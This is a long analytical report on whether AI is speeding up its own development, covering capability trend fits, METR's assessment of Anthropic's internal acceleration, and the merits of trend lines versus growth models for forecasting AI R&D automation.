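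Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could hardly help at all. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, so the current value could be much higher. If the gain per point started at zero and rose steadily, a fourfold total would put it at about 17 per cent by the end, above the threshold for r = 1. A twofold total would put it at about 9 per cent.

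METR's survey gives a weak reason to doubt such a steep rise. Respondents put the value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year, the uplift's growth works out to about 3 per cent per point in the past year and under 2 per cent per point in the next. Respondents therefore did not expect each point to help more than the last, though they may be bad at forecasting.

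Companies' spending on running AI for research gives another way to estimate the same quantity. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the rise in effort per ECI point equals that spending as a share of all research spending, multiplied by a factor γ, which measures how well a better model substitutes for running more copies of a worse one. Estimates from 2023 imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, though they may not apply to today's agents. For effort to rise by 15 per cent per point, running AI would have to take up about half of the research budget if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. The spending share is therefore worth knowing, but the companies have not published it.

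Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies report how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of people. The spending data would help fill the gap in the spending estimate, and the time data would supply the p in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomised trial of how much productivity rises with extra capability. A company could run one by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, so nobody would have to work without AI.

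## Would self-acceleration show in trend data, and does it?

Company figures on AI's help with research are hard to convert into a speed of progress, so analysts also look for the effect in the progress itself. If AI sped up AI research by a growing amount, capabilities would improve faster and faster, and several other trends would change too. But each of these changes could also have a cause other than AI speeding up research.

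### Five signs and their other explanations

| Possible sign | Why self-acceleration would produce it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times keep getting shorter | Each advance speeds up the next | Spending that grows faster every year, or a mix of slow and fast trends |
| Progress outruns the growth in staff and training compute | AI supplies the extra research effort | A big discovery, better data, or training aimed at the benchmarks |
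| Running AI takes a growing share of research compute | AI work replaces human work | Enthusiasm for new tools, even if the extra work adds little |
| Internal models pull further ahead of released ones | A company's AI helps its owner first | Longer safety testing, or models too expensive to sell |
| Chip price-performance rises above its old line | AI speeds up chip design | A new generation of chips, or lower profit margins |

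Shortening doubling times are the most direct evidence of self-acceleration, but over a year or two they can look like either of two other patterns. On a logarithmic scale, a breakthrough can raise the trend line once without changing its slope, and a new method can make the line steeper once, after which it stays straight. Only a line that keeps getting steeper matches the single-loop model with a return to research above 1.

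The trend in chip price-performance can bend for ordinary reasons. The switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips steepened it more than AI would by doubling the pace of chip design, so a few quarters of fast growth can't show that AI is speeding up design. To show that, the trend would have to stay above its old path through at least one more generation of chips.

A growing share of research compute is weak evidence too, since it measures use of the tools and not what researchers discover with them.

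### What the public series show

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It used the logarithms of time horizons, so a straight line on that measure meant exponential growth.

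A flexible curve can always follow past data closely, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a tenth of the data, changed which curve scored best.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on each of these measures, so the data were not enough to determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and one straight line predicted it best.

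Progress did speed up, but the pattern looks more like a single change of method than AI speeding up its own development. Within a few months in 2024, companies began to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering. AI did little AI research then, so it is unlikely to have caused the speed-up. The two-line fit also depends on hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known that a new kind of model was coming.

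WeirdML may not show the speed-up because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't emphasised. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a bend in its trend would be hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

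Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the ECI frontier has risen in a nearly straight line, at 14 points a year. Among the models that set new records in Epoch AI's table, scores rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The match is partly luck, because starting from o1, which came three months after o1-mini, lowers the earlier rate to 11.5. Most scores also have a 90 per cent interval several points wide. Still, a large and growing acceleration across the industry should have been visible by mid-2026, and no such acceleration appears in the data.

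METR's time horizons show a sharper acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January 2026 update, puts their growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024, which shortens the doubling time from about seven and a half months to three and a half. The post also gives a reason to expect the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training, so companies could increase its compute much faster than their total compute. Once it takes a sizeable share of the total, its compute can grow only about as fast as the total does.

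The same data can support the opposite forecast. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to METR's time horizons and found that its inflection point had already passed. After that point the horizon still lengthens, but by less and less. They fitted the curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a forecast of their own.

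The simplest S-curve has its inflection point at half its final level, so a time horizon that has passed that point has less than one doubling left. If the horizon had already passed it when METR estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in January, the ceiling would be below about 11 hours. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Those results count against an inflection point that early, but not against a later one. An S-curve looks exponential until near its midpoint, so the early part of the record can't locate the ceiling.

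METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its test has too few tasks that long. Estimates reached this limit just as companies began to report large effects from AI. The time horizon would otherwise be the natural place to look for shortening doubling times, since the AI Futures Project's case for a superexponential curve rests on long tasks becoming easier relative to one another.

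A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, which starts with 5 per cent of the revenue, grows 10-fold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year, 4.3-fold in the second and 5.5-fold in the third.

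### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The public series leave out unreleased models, where an AI company's own use of AI should show up earliest. The first detailed study of them by outsiders is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which came out on 5 November.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October and held around fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute, headcount and AI use, and its own forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model use, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

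METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the project's staff shared this judgement, but some disagreement remained.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal models. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

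The confidence interval doesn't account for uncertainty about METR's choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

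Anthropic's released models provide a rough check. On Epoch AI's index, the score of Anthropic's best model rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. If the second period runs to Claude Opus 5 in July, which scored slightly below Fable 5, the ratio is 1.4. Outsiders can therefore see a speed-up at Anthropic without the secret data, but its size depends on which model ends the second period.

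Catching up probably accounts for some of Anthropic's acceleration. Sonnet 4.5 was about three points behind the best model when it came out, while Fable 5 set the record. A company that starts behind can learn from methods its rivals have already shown to work, so it can speed up while the frontier moves at its old pace. That would also explain why Anthropic's trend line bent upward while the industry's did not.

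#### A step or a steeper line?

The scores of released models alone could still fit a one-time jump instead of a faster trend. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its own best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1 point above it. Help from a much stronger model had not lifted the next release far above the old trend. However, Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and was not a test of how far Anthropic could push the frontier.

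Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out this reading. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, and all were better than anything Anthropic had released. When they are included, the scores keep rising at the faster rate after Mythos. Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card (the safety and capability report a company publishes with a model) for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models.

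The gap between Anthropic's internal and released models is ambiguous evidence of self-acceleration. AI may be helping Anthropic build models faster than it can release them, but extra caution about releases would also widen the gap, even if research went no faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for slower progress in September.

#### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

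METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started to increase its training compute faster. Its best guess was that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in October, perhaps 80 per cent. It thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's part had grown since.

If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times what it was before. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, less than the doubling in the headlines. This is a guess, and both the doubling and the 80 per cent share are very uncertain.

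80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the argument against other explanations, which is that a hiring spree, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but not kept it going for a year. The history of reasoning models weakens this argument. One change of method made the industry's trend line more than twice as steep, and it has stayed that steep for two years. A breakthrough at Anthropic in late 2025 could in principle have done the same, and most of the evidence that would rule it out is secret.

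Staff estimates point towards AI, but they are less reliable because people tend to overestimate such gains, as earlier surveys showed. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR also heard that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon matter more.

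Training compute has been supplying about 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute at the frontier. If the same held at Anthropic and growth in training compute did not speed up, then by a rough calculation growth from other sources had to become 3.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double (0.6 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2). METR itself thought a large acceleration would be surprising because it would take a remarkable increase in other inputs.

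With λ = 1, making software progress 3.5 times as fast requires 3.5 times the research effort. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a 12-fold gain in researchers' output raises effort that much only if their work makes up half of all research effort (√12 ≈ 3.5). If it makes up a third, effort rises 2.3-fold and total progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. So if the staff's reports are accurate, they are consistent with a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times, but METR found them hard to interpret.

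#### Bottlenecks

METR looked for signs that progress would soon run into a limit on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data. It found no evidence of a bottleneck significant enough to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and saw no sharply diminishing returns. It concluded that there was a considerable risk of still faster acceleration.

This is relevant to the dispute about experiments because, if research labour and compute were strong complements, a 12-fold rise in labour alone should already have hit a limit. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, with equal weights, adding labour alone could never raise research output more than 2-fold, which is too little to make software progress 3.5 times as fast. But Anthropic's compute for experiments was presumably growing at the same time, and the true rise in labour may be far below 12-fold. METR also changed its view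 of several bottlenecks more than once as it saw more detailed information, so it was not confident in its conclusion.

#### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its overall conclusions. METR was free to publish those conclusions and to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than they should on a question this important.

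Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and thought it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

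METR said its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness. It said the estimate could also be too high, because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow or because the index covers tasks that are easy to grade. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration could be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones.

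### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's published estimates rose over the same months, but they measured somewhat different things. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one, which METR had access to. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

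Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's November figure of about 2 is compatible with that lower bound. The wording therefore seems to have changed more than the numbers between August and November, because Anthropic and METR had both been working with estimates close to 2.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress into one, and a speedup estimate with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 can't show whether the company has reached it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

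### The sceptical reading

Naam (2026) argued against acceleration in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* in September, before METR published. Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but sees no sign of runaway acceleration in the data. He argues that each step of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the current pace. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

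AI's help can raise the level of capability without raising the rate of progress if ideas get harder to find at the same time. This would reconcile heavy AI use with a straight trend line. The ECI frontier fits this explanation well. From late 2024 to mid-2026, AI went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, while the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year.

In the November evidence, the rate rose at one leading company, Anthropic, both by METR's estimate and on Epoch AI's public scores. Anthropic may be the only company that sped up, and others may not follow. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is weaker evidence of acceleration, but it is also above 1.

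A single doubling of the rate of progress doesn't refute Naam's main claim, that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because a loop of any strength can produce one if AI's help grows quickly enough for a while. The test for self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues proposed requires knowing how much research effort rises with each ECI point. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold gain in March and a 12-fold gain by October. If their models improved at about 27 points a year, they improved by about 16 points in those seven months, so the reported gain grew by ln 3 / 16, or about 7 per cent, per point.

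Multiplying that by 6.5 and by the return to research, r, gives 0.45 if r is 1 and 0.95 if r is 2.1. Acceleration sustains itself only above 1, so the result falls just short even with a high r and gains as large as the staff report. Naam's estimate corresponds to a result between 0.1 and 0.2. The staff's reports probably overstate the true gains, so the actual result is likely to be between his figure and the one based on their reports, but METR's published evidence isn't enough to determine where.

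Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same. He and METR at least agree on the need for better data.

### How many more months would settle it?

Data from the next few months could show whether the speed-up was temporary. If Anthropic's pace dropped from about 27 points a year back to 14, its scores would fall behind the steeper trend line by about 1.1 points a month. Record-setting models on Epoch AI's index typically lie about 1.2 points from their trend line. After four months the gap would be more than three times that distance, so a return to the old slope should be clear by spring 2027.

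A steeper straight line is much harder to distinguish from one that is still getting steeper. Suppose the pace rises by the same number of points a year, every year, and an analyst tries to measure that rise from T years of data with n new models a year, each about s points from the curve. The uncertainty (standard error) in the estimated rise is roughly

27 × s / (T^2.5 × √n)

The number of years matters far more than the number of models, since doubling the length of the record cuts the uncertainty by a factor of 5.7 and doubling the number of models cuts it by only 1.4. With s = 1.2 and 7.5 record-setting models a year, as on Epoch AI's index since late 2024, and October 2025 as the starting point, an analyst would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise after these periods:

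| Rise in the pace each year | Months needed from October 2025 | Further months after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 17 | 4 |
| 7 points a year | 22 | 9 |
| 3.5 points a year | 29 | 16 |

A rise of 14 means that Anthropic's rate of progress increases every year by as much as its entire pre-2025 rate. The thirteen months of data available in November were enough to detect only a rise of at least about 27 points a year, so METR's 1.9 is consistent with either a steeper straight line or a fairly strong continuing acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration might begin slowly, in which case it would take until 2028 to detect.

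These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the index keeps measuring progress equally well as scores rise and that companies do not change their behaviour. The time horizon can already no longer be measured reliably at its upper end. Amodei has also called for the industry to slow down, and a deliberate slowdown would flatten the trend line even if the feedback were getting stronger.

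Even a clear upward curve would not show how much AI contributed, because staff and compute are growing too. To separate these effects, a company would have to publish its monthly training compute, experimental compute and headcount alongside its internal scores. Anthropic showed METR figures of this kind but withheld much of the detail because competitors might use it.

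## Should forecasters replace trend lines with growth models?

If nobody can detect a slow acceleration before 2028, forecasters have to choose among three main types of model before they know which is right. A *fitted trend* extends the past growth rate. A *fitted superexponential curve*, like the one in the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, adds a rate at which growth speeds up. A *growth model with explicit inputs* projects computing power, staff and AI's share of the work, then calculates progress from them.

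| Model | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend | One measured series | Misses a lasting change in research inputs or feedback |
| Fitted superexponential curve | One long, accurate series | A small error in the curvature moves dates by years |
| Growth model with explicit inputs | A forecast of every input, plus values for returns, bottlenecks and automation | Guessed parameters or out-of-date inputs decide the answer |

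A growth model gives the same forecast as the trend line if its inputs keep growing at their old pace and the feedback stays as strong as it was. Switching models therefore matters only to a forecaster who expects one of those things to change.

### How long the models agree

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and the feedback exponent m, which sets how the growth rate changes as efficiency rises, is −0.1, 0 or 0.1. The single-loop formula, with a starting growth rate of ln 3, gives these gains:

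| Years | m = −0.1 | m = 0 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 7-fold | 9-fold | 12-fold |
| 5 | 80-fold | 243-fold | 2,900-fold |
| 8 | 550-fold | 6,600-fold | 1.5 billion-fold |

Over the first two years, the slowest curve averages 2.7-fold growth a year and the fastest 3.5-fold. Published estimates of the current rate for frontier models run from 2.5-fold to 10-fold, so nobody could use them to tell the curves apart. With λ at 1, the three exponents correspond to a return to research, r, of 0.91, 1 and 1.11. The available estimates of r are also much further apart than these values.

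The Epoch Capabilities Index would hardly help. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the index keeps following the combined growth of compute and efficiency, the index's growth would go from 14 points a year today to about 13, 14 or 15.6 points a year after two years.

A trend line stays accurate for less time in a field that moves faster. In the formula, time appears only multiplied by the starting growth rate, so each curve separates from the trend line after a set number of doublings rather than years. The m = 0.1 curve reaches 1.5 times the trend line's value after about 3.7 doublings on the old trend. That takes two years and four months if efficiency triples every year, but just over a year if it grows tenfold.

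### Models with explicit inputs

In the best-known growth models of AI, spending buys chips, and the chips' computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which speeds up research and, in some models, raises the income that pays for more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues describe Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model as an early formal model of AI takeoff. Its inputs include spending on training, the returns to hardware and software research, and how easily automated tasks can substitute for the rest. Its main output is the time between AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, and Davidson's median was about three years. The most important guesses are how much training compute an AI would need to do every task and how much less it would need for the first 20 per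 cent, neither of which an experiment could have settled in 2023.

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) models the same chain within the whole economy. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and a third calculates output, consumption and new investment. Users can change the returns to research, how well AI and human work complement each other, the limits on hardware efficiency and the requirements for full automation. The model then projects economic growth, investment, automation and the split of compute between training and running AI over time.

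GATE calculates what a planner would invest to give consumers the most value over time. Its results therefore estimate how much investment would be worthwhile if the parameters were right, not how much companies will spend. Optional settings make the planner short-sighted or unsure what compute will achieve. Epoch AI also notes that the model simplifies by leaving out data, treating algorithmic progress as one number that is the same at every scale, and assuming a fixed set of tasks.

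The AI Futures Model, which replaced the group's *AI 2027* forecasting method, takes projections of compute and human staff and runs many simulations with different parameter values. It outputs dates for milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Until August 2026, the model dated that milestone using an estimate of the time horizon it would require. The AI Futures Project then added two other methods, because nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite one did. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue as capabilities rise. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

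A simple version of the uplift method has only three parameters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the quantity (uplift − 1) doubled every 5 months, and that the Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the milestone in about May 2028. Changing one guess at a time gives these results:

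| Assumption | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| The milestone needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |

Here the definition of the milestone matters less than the two numbers that describe the present. This is an advantage over the time horizon method because companies can measure present uplift, though so far they have mostly asked their staff to estimate it.

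The full model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa objected to that number in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), noting that changing only the parameter for how superexponential the time horizon trend is could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has 8 parameters and assumes that the tasks left to people always limit AI's contribution, that AI never automates all of the work, and that compute growth slows after 2029. Even so, its median date for AI automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032.

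Kwa calls his parameter ranges "basically educated guesses". The two parameters that affect the date most are how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute has to rise to automate a given share of the remaining tasks. He would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought it infeasible, since AI did very little AI research before 2025. Every model of this kind has the same problem, because its most important parameter describes something that has only just begun to happen.

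### The case for the trend line

A trend line has one slope to estimate, and Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts support the method across many technologies. The slope also reflects any feedback already present, as it did in Moore's law. A growth model that adds AI's help on top of a fitted trend can therefore count the same help twice. The AI Futures Project found a version of this error in its own model, which overestimated how fast progress would be because it assumed AI was not yet speeding it up.

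Forecasters can also estimate the slope without agreeing about bottlenecks. Even if two of them disagree completely about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, they will fit nearly the same line to the same data and should make nearly the same forecast for the next year or two.

All of this depends on research inputs continuing to grow as they have in the past. Much of the debate is about whether AI will speed up that growth, but shortages of money, chips or staff could also slow it.

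### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon trend. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency comes from an idea production function whose only input is compute for experiments, so in steady growth it rises r times as fast as that compute does. If experimental and training compute grow together,

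growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. If ε and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

To check that ε is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same algorithms at every size. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose in a nearly straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, and one slope fitted both families well (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how compute was divided between model size and training text). They don't consider the test decisive, because the line flattened slightly at the top and most of the time horizons were estimates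 from other benchmarks.

OpenAI projects that its spending growth will slow from about 2028. Under the formula, this means an AI with a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 per cent success, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

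The model excludes a software-only loop by assumption, since neither human nor AI labour is an input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, whose number kept growing at its old rate, halving compute growth still cut time horizon growth by about 45 per cent. But that check doesn't cover AI labour, which grows as AI models improve. The forecast is best read as what happens if compute growth slows before AI can do much of the research.

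Uncertainty about inputs can be about as large as uncertainty about feedback. If training compute grows fivefold a year for five years, it rises about 3,100-fold. If growth drops to 1.6-fold a year after the second year, roughly what would happen if spending grew only as fast as the economy, the total is about 100-fold. This 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the 36-fold difference in efficiency between m = −0.1 and m = 0.1 over the same five years. Slower compute growth would also slow efficiency gains, because experiments need compute too.

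### How forecasters have judged the chance of acceleration

In a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025), 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold. This meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

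If effective compute grew 15-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, fivefold from training compute and threefold from algorithms, then meeting the threshold of a threefold speed-up would require growth of about 3,400-fold a year. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely. If compute kept growing fivefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 675-fold a year. On the m = 0.1 curve, efficiency takes more than seven years to start growing that fast, so anyone who expected the speed-up by 2029 must have assumed much stronger feedback.

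The forecasters also said how test results would change their estimates. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median superforecaster's estimate would rise from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' would stay at about 20. If AI only beat people on day-long tasks in METR's RE-Bench test, neither group's estimate would change much, because many already expected that by 2027. The sample is tiny, and on several questions participants' estimates differed by factors of hundreds or more. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, which suggests 8 per cent may be low, but that estimate covers one company and a smaller speed-up.

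### The track record so far

Simple trend lines have been too slow. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR extrapolated naively from OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, using the past doubling time of 218 days. This predicted a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release in December 2024. The same line would have reached just under three hours by spring 2026, while METR measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, but the gap is large. METR had warned in the paper that such forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point, and it expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

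In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would imply by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that these figures, too, had underestimated progress. By his scoring, superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

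The superexponential forecast predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress at about 65 per cent of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised that to about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace from its start in spring 2025, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. An error of a quarter or a third is good for such a detailed scenario, but the test covers only the early part, before the scenario's curve bends sharply upwards.

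Forecasts from the growth model with explicit inputs have shifted considerably. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published the model. In August, estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement was weak evidence, because the same person had guessed the parameters for all three, and the group admitted that it might have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

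METR's report on Anthropic then came as a surprise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Fewer than 4 per cent of the simulations behind even their most aggressive August forecast had reached that level by November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

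The group responded by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. Those gave a median date of February 2027 for a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team. Simple extrapolations of several recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

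Filtering a model in this way is risky. When 96 per cent of its simulations are wrong about the present, the remaining 4 per cent have unusual combinations of parameters that nobody chose carefully. The group also found that the answer depended on which facts it filtered by. Adding the condition that AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold in May gave later dates. The group offered several possible reasons for the miss but reached no firm conclusion, so the model could miss again in either direction.

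Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have revised their forecasts too quickly. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, so it can't show that an AI that excels at research will soon match experts in every field. Matching them may require data that laboratories can't produce. Tadepalli also thinks that more compute for experiments probably helped drive the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause. If he is right, part of the speed-up came from an outside input, and a model that attributes that part to feedback will forecast too much acceleration.

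There is also a dispute about what the trends measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizon forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks in ordinary work than the extrapolations imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Replacing trend lines with a growth model can't fix this, because a model calibrated to benchmark scores still forecasts those scores rather than performance in ordinary work.

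### A procedure that uses both

A forecaster can use the trend line for the near future and a growth model after that, adjusting the weight given to each version of the growth model as new data come in.

A growth model first needs separate forecasts of training compute, compute for experiments, staff and the cost of running AI for research, each with a fast and a slow version. These forecasts easily go out of date. When the AI Futures Project published its August forecast, it hadn't updated its compute and staff series since the previous December. Real-world dates also need to allow for policy that slows development. The group's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown.

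If the inputs look likely to keep growing as before, the trend line is the best forecast for the next three or four doublings. For algorithmic efficiency, that is about two to two and a half years if efficiency triples every year, and about one year if it grows tenfold every year. If an input is about to slow, the slope should fall in proportion to that input's share of past growth.

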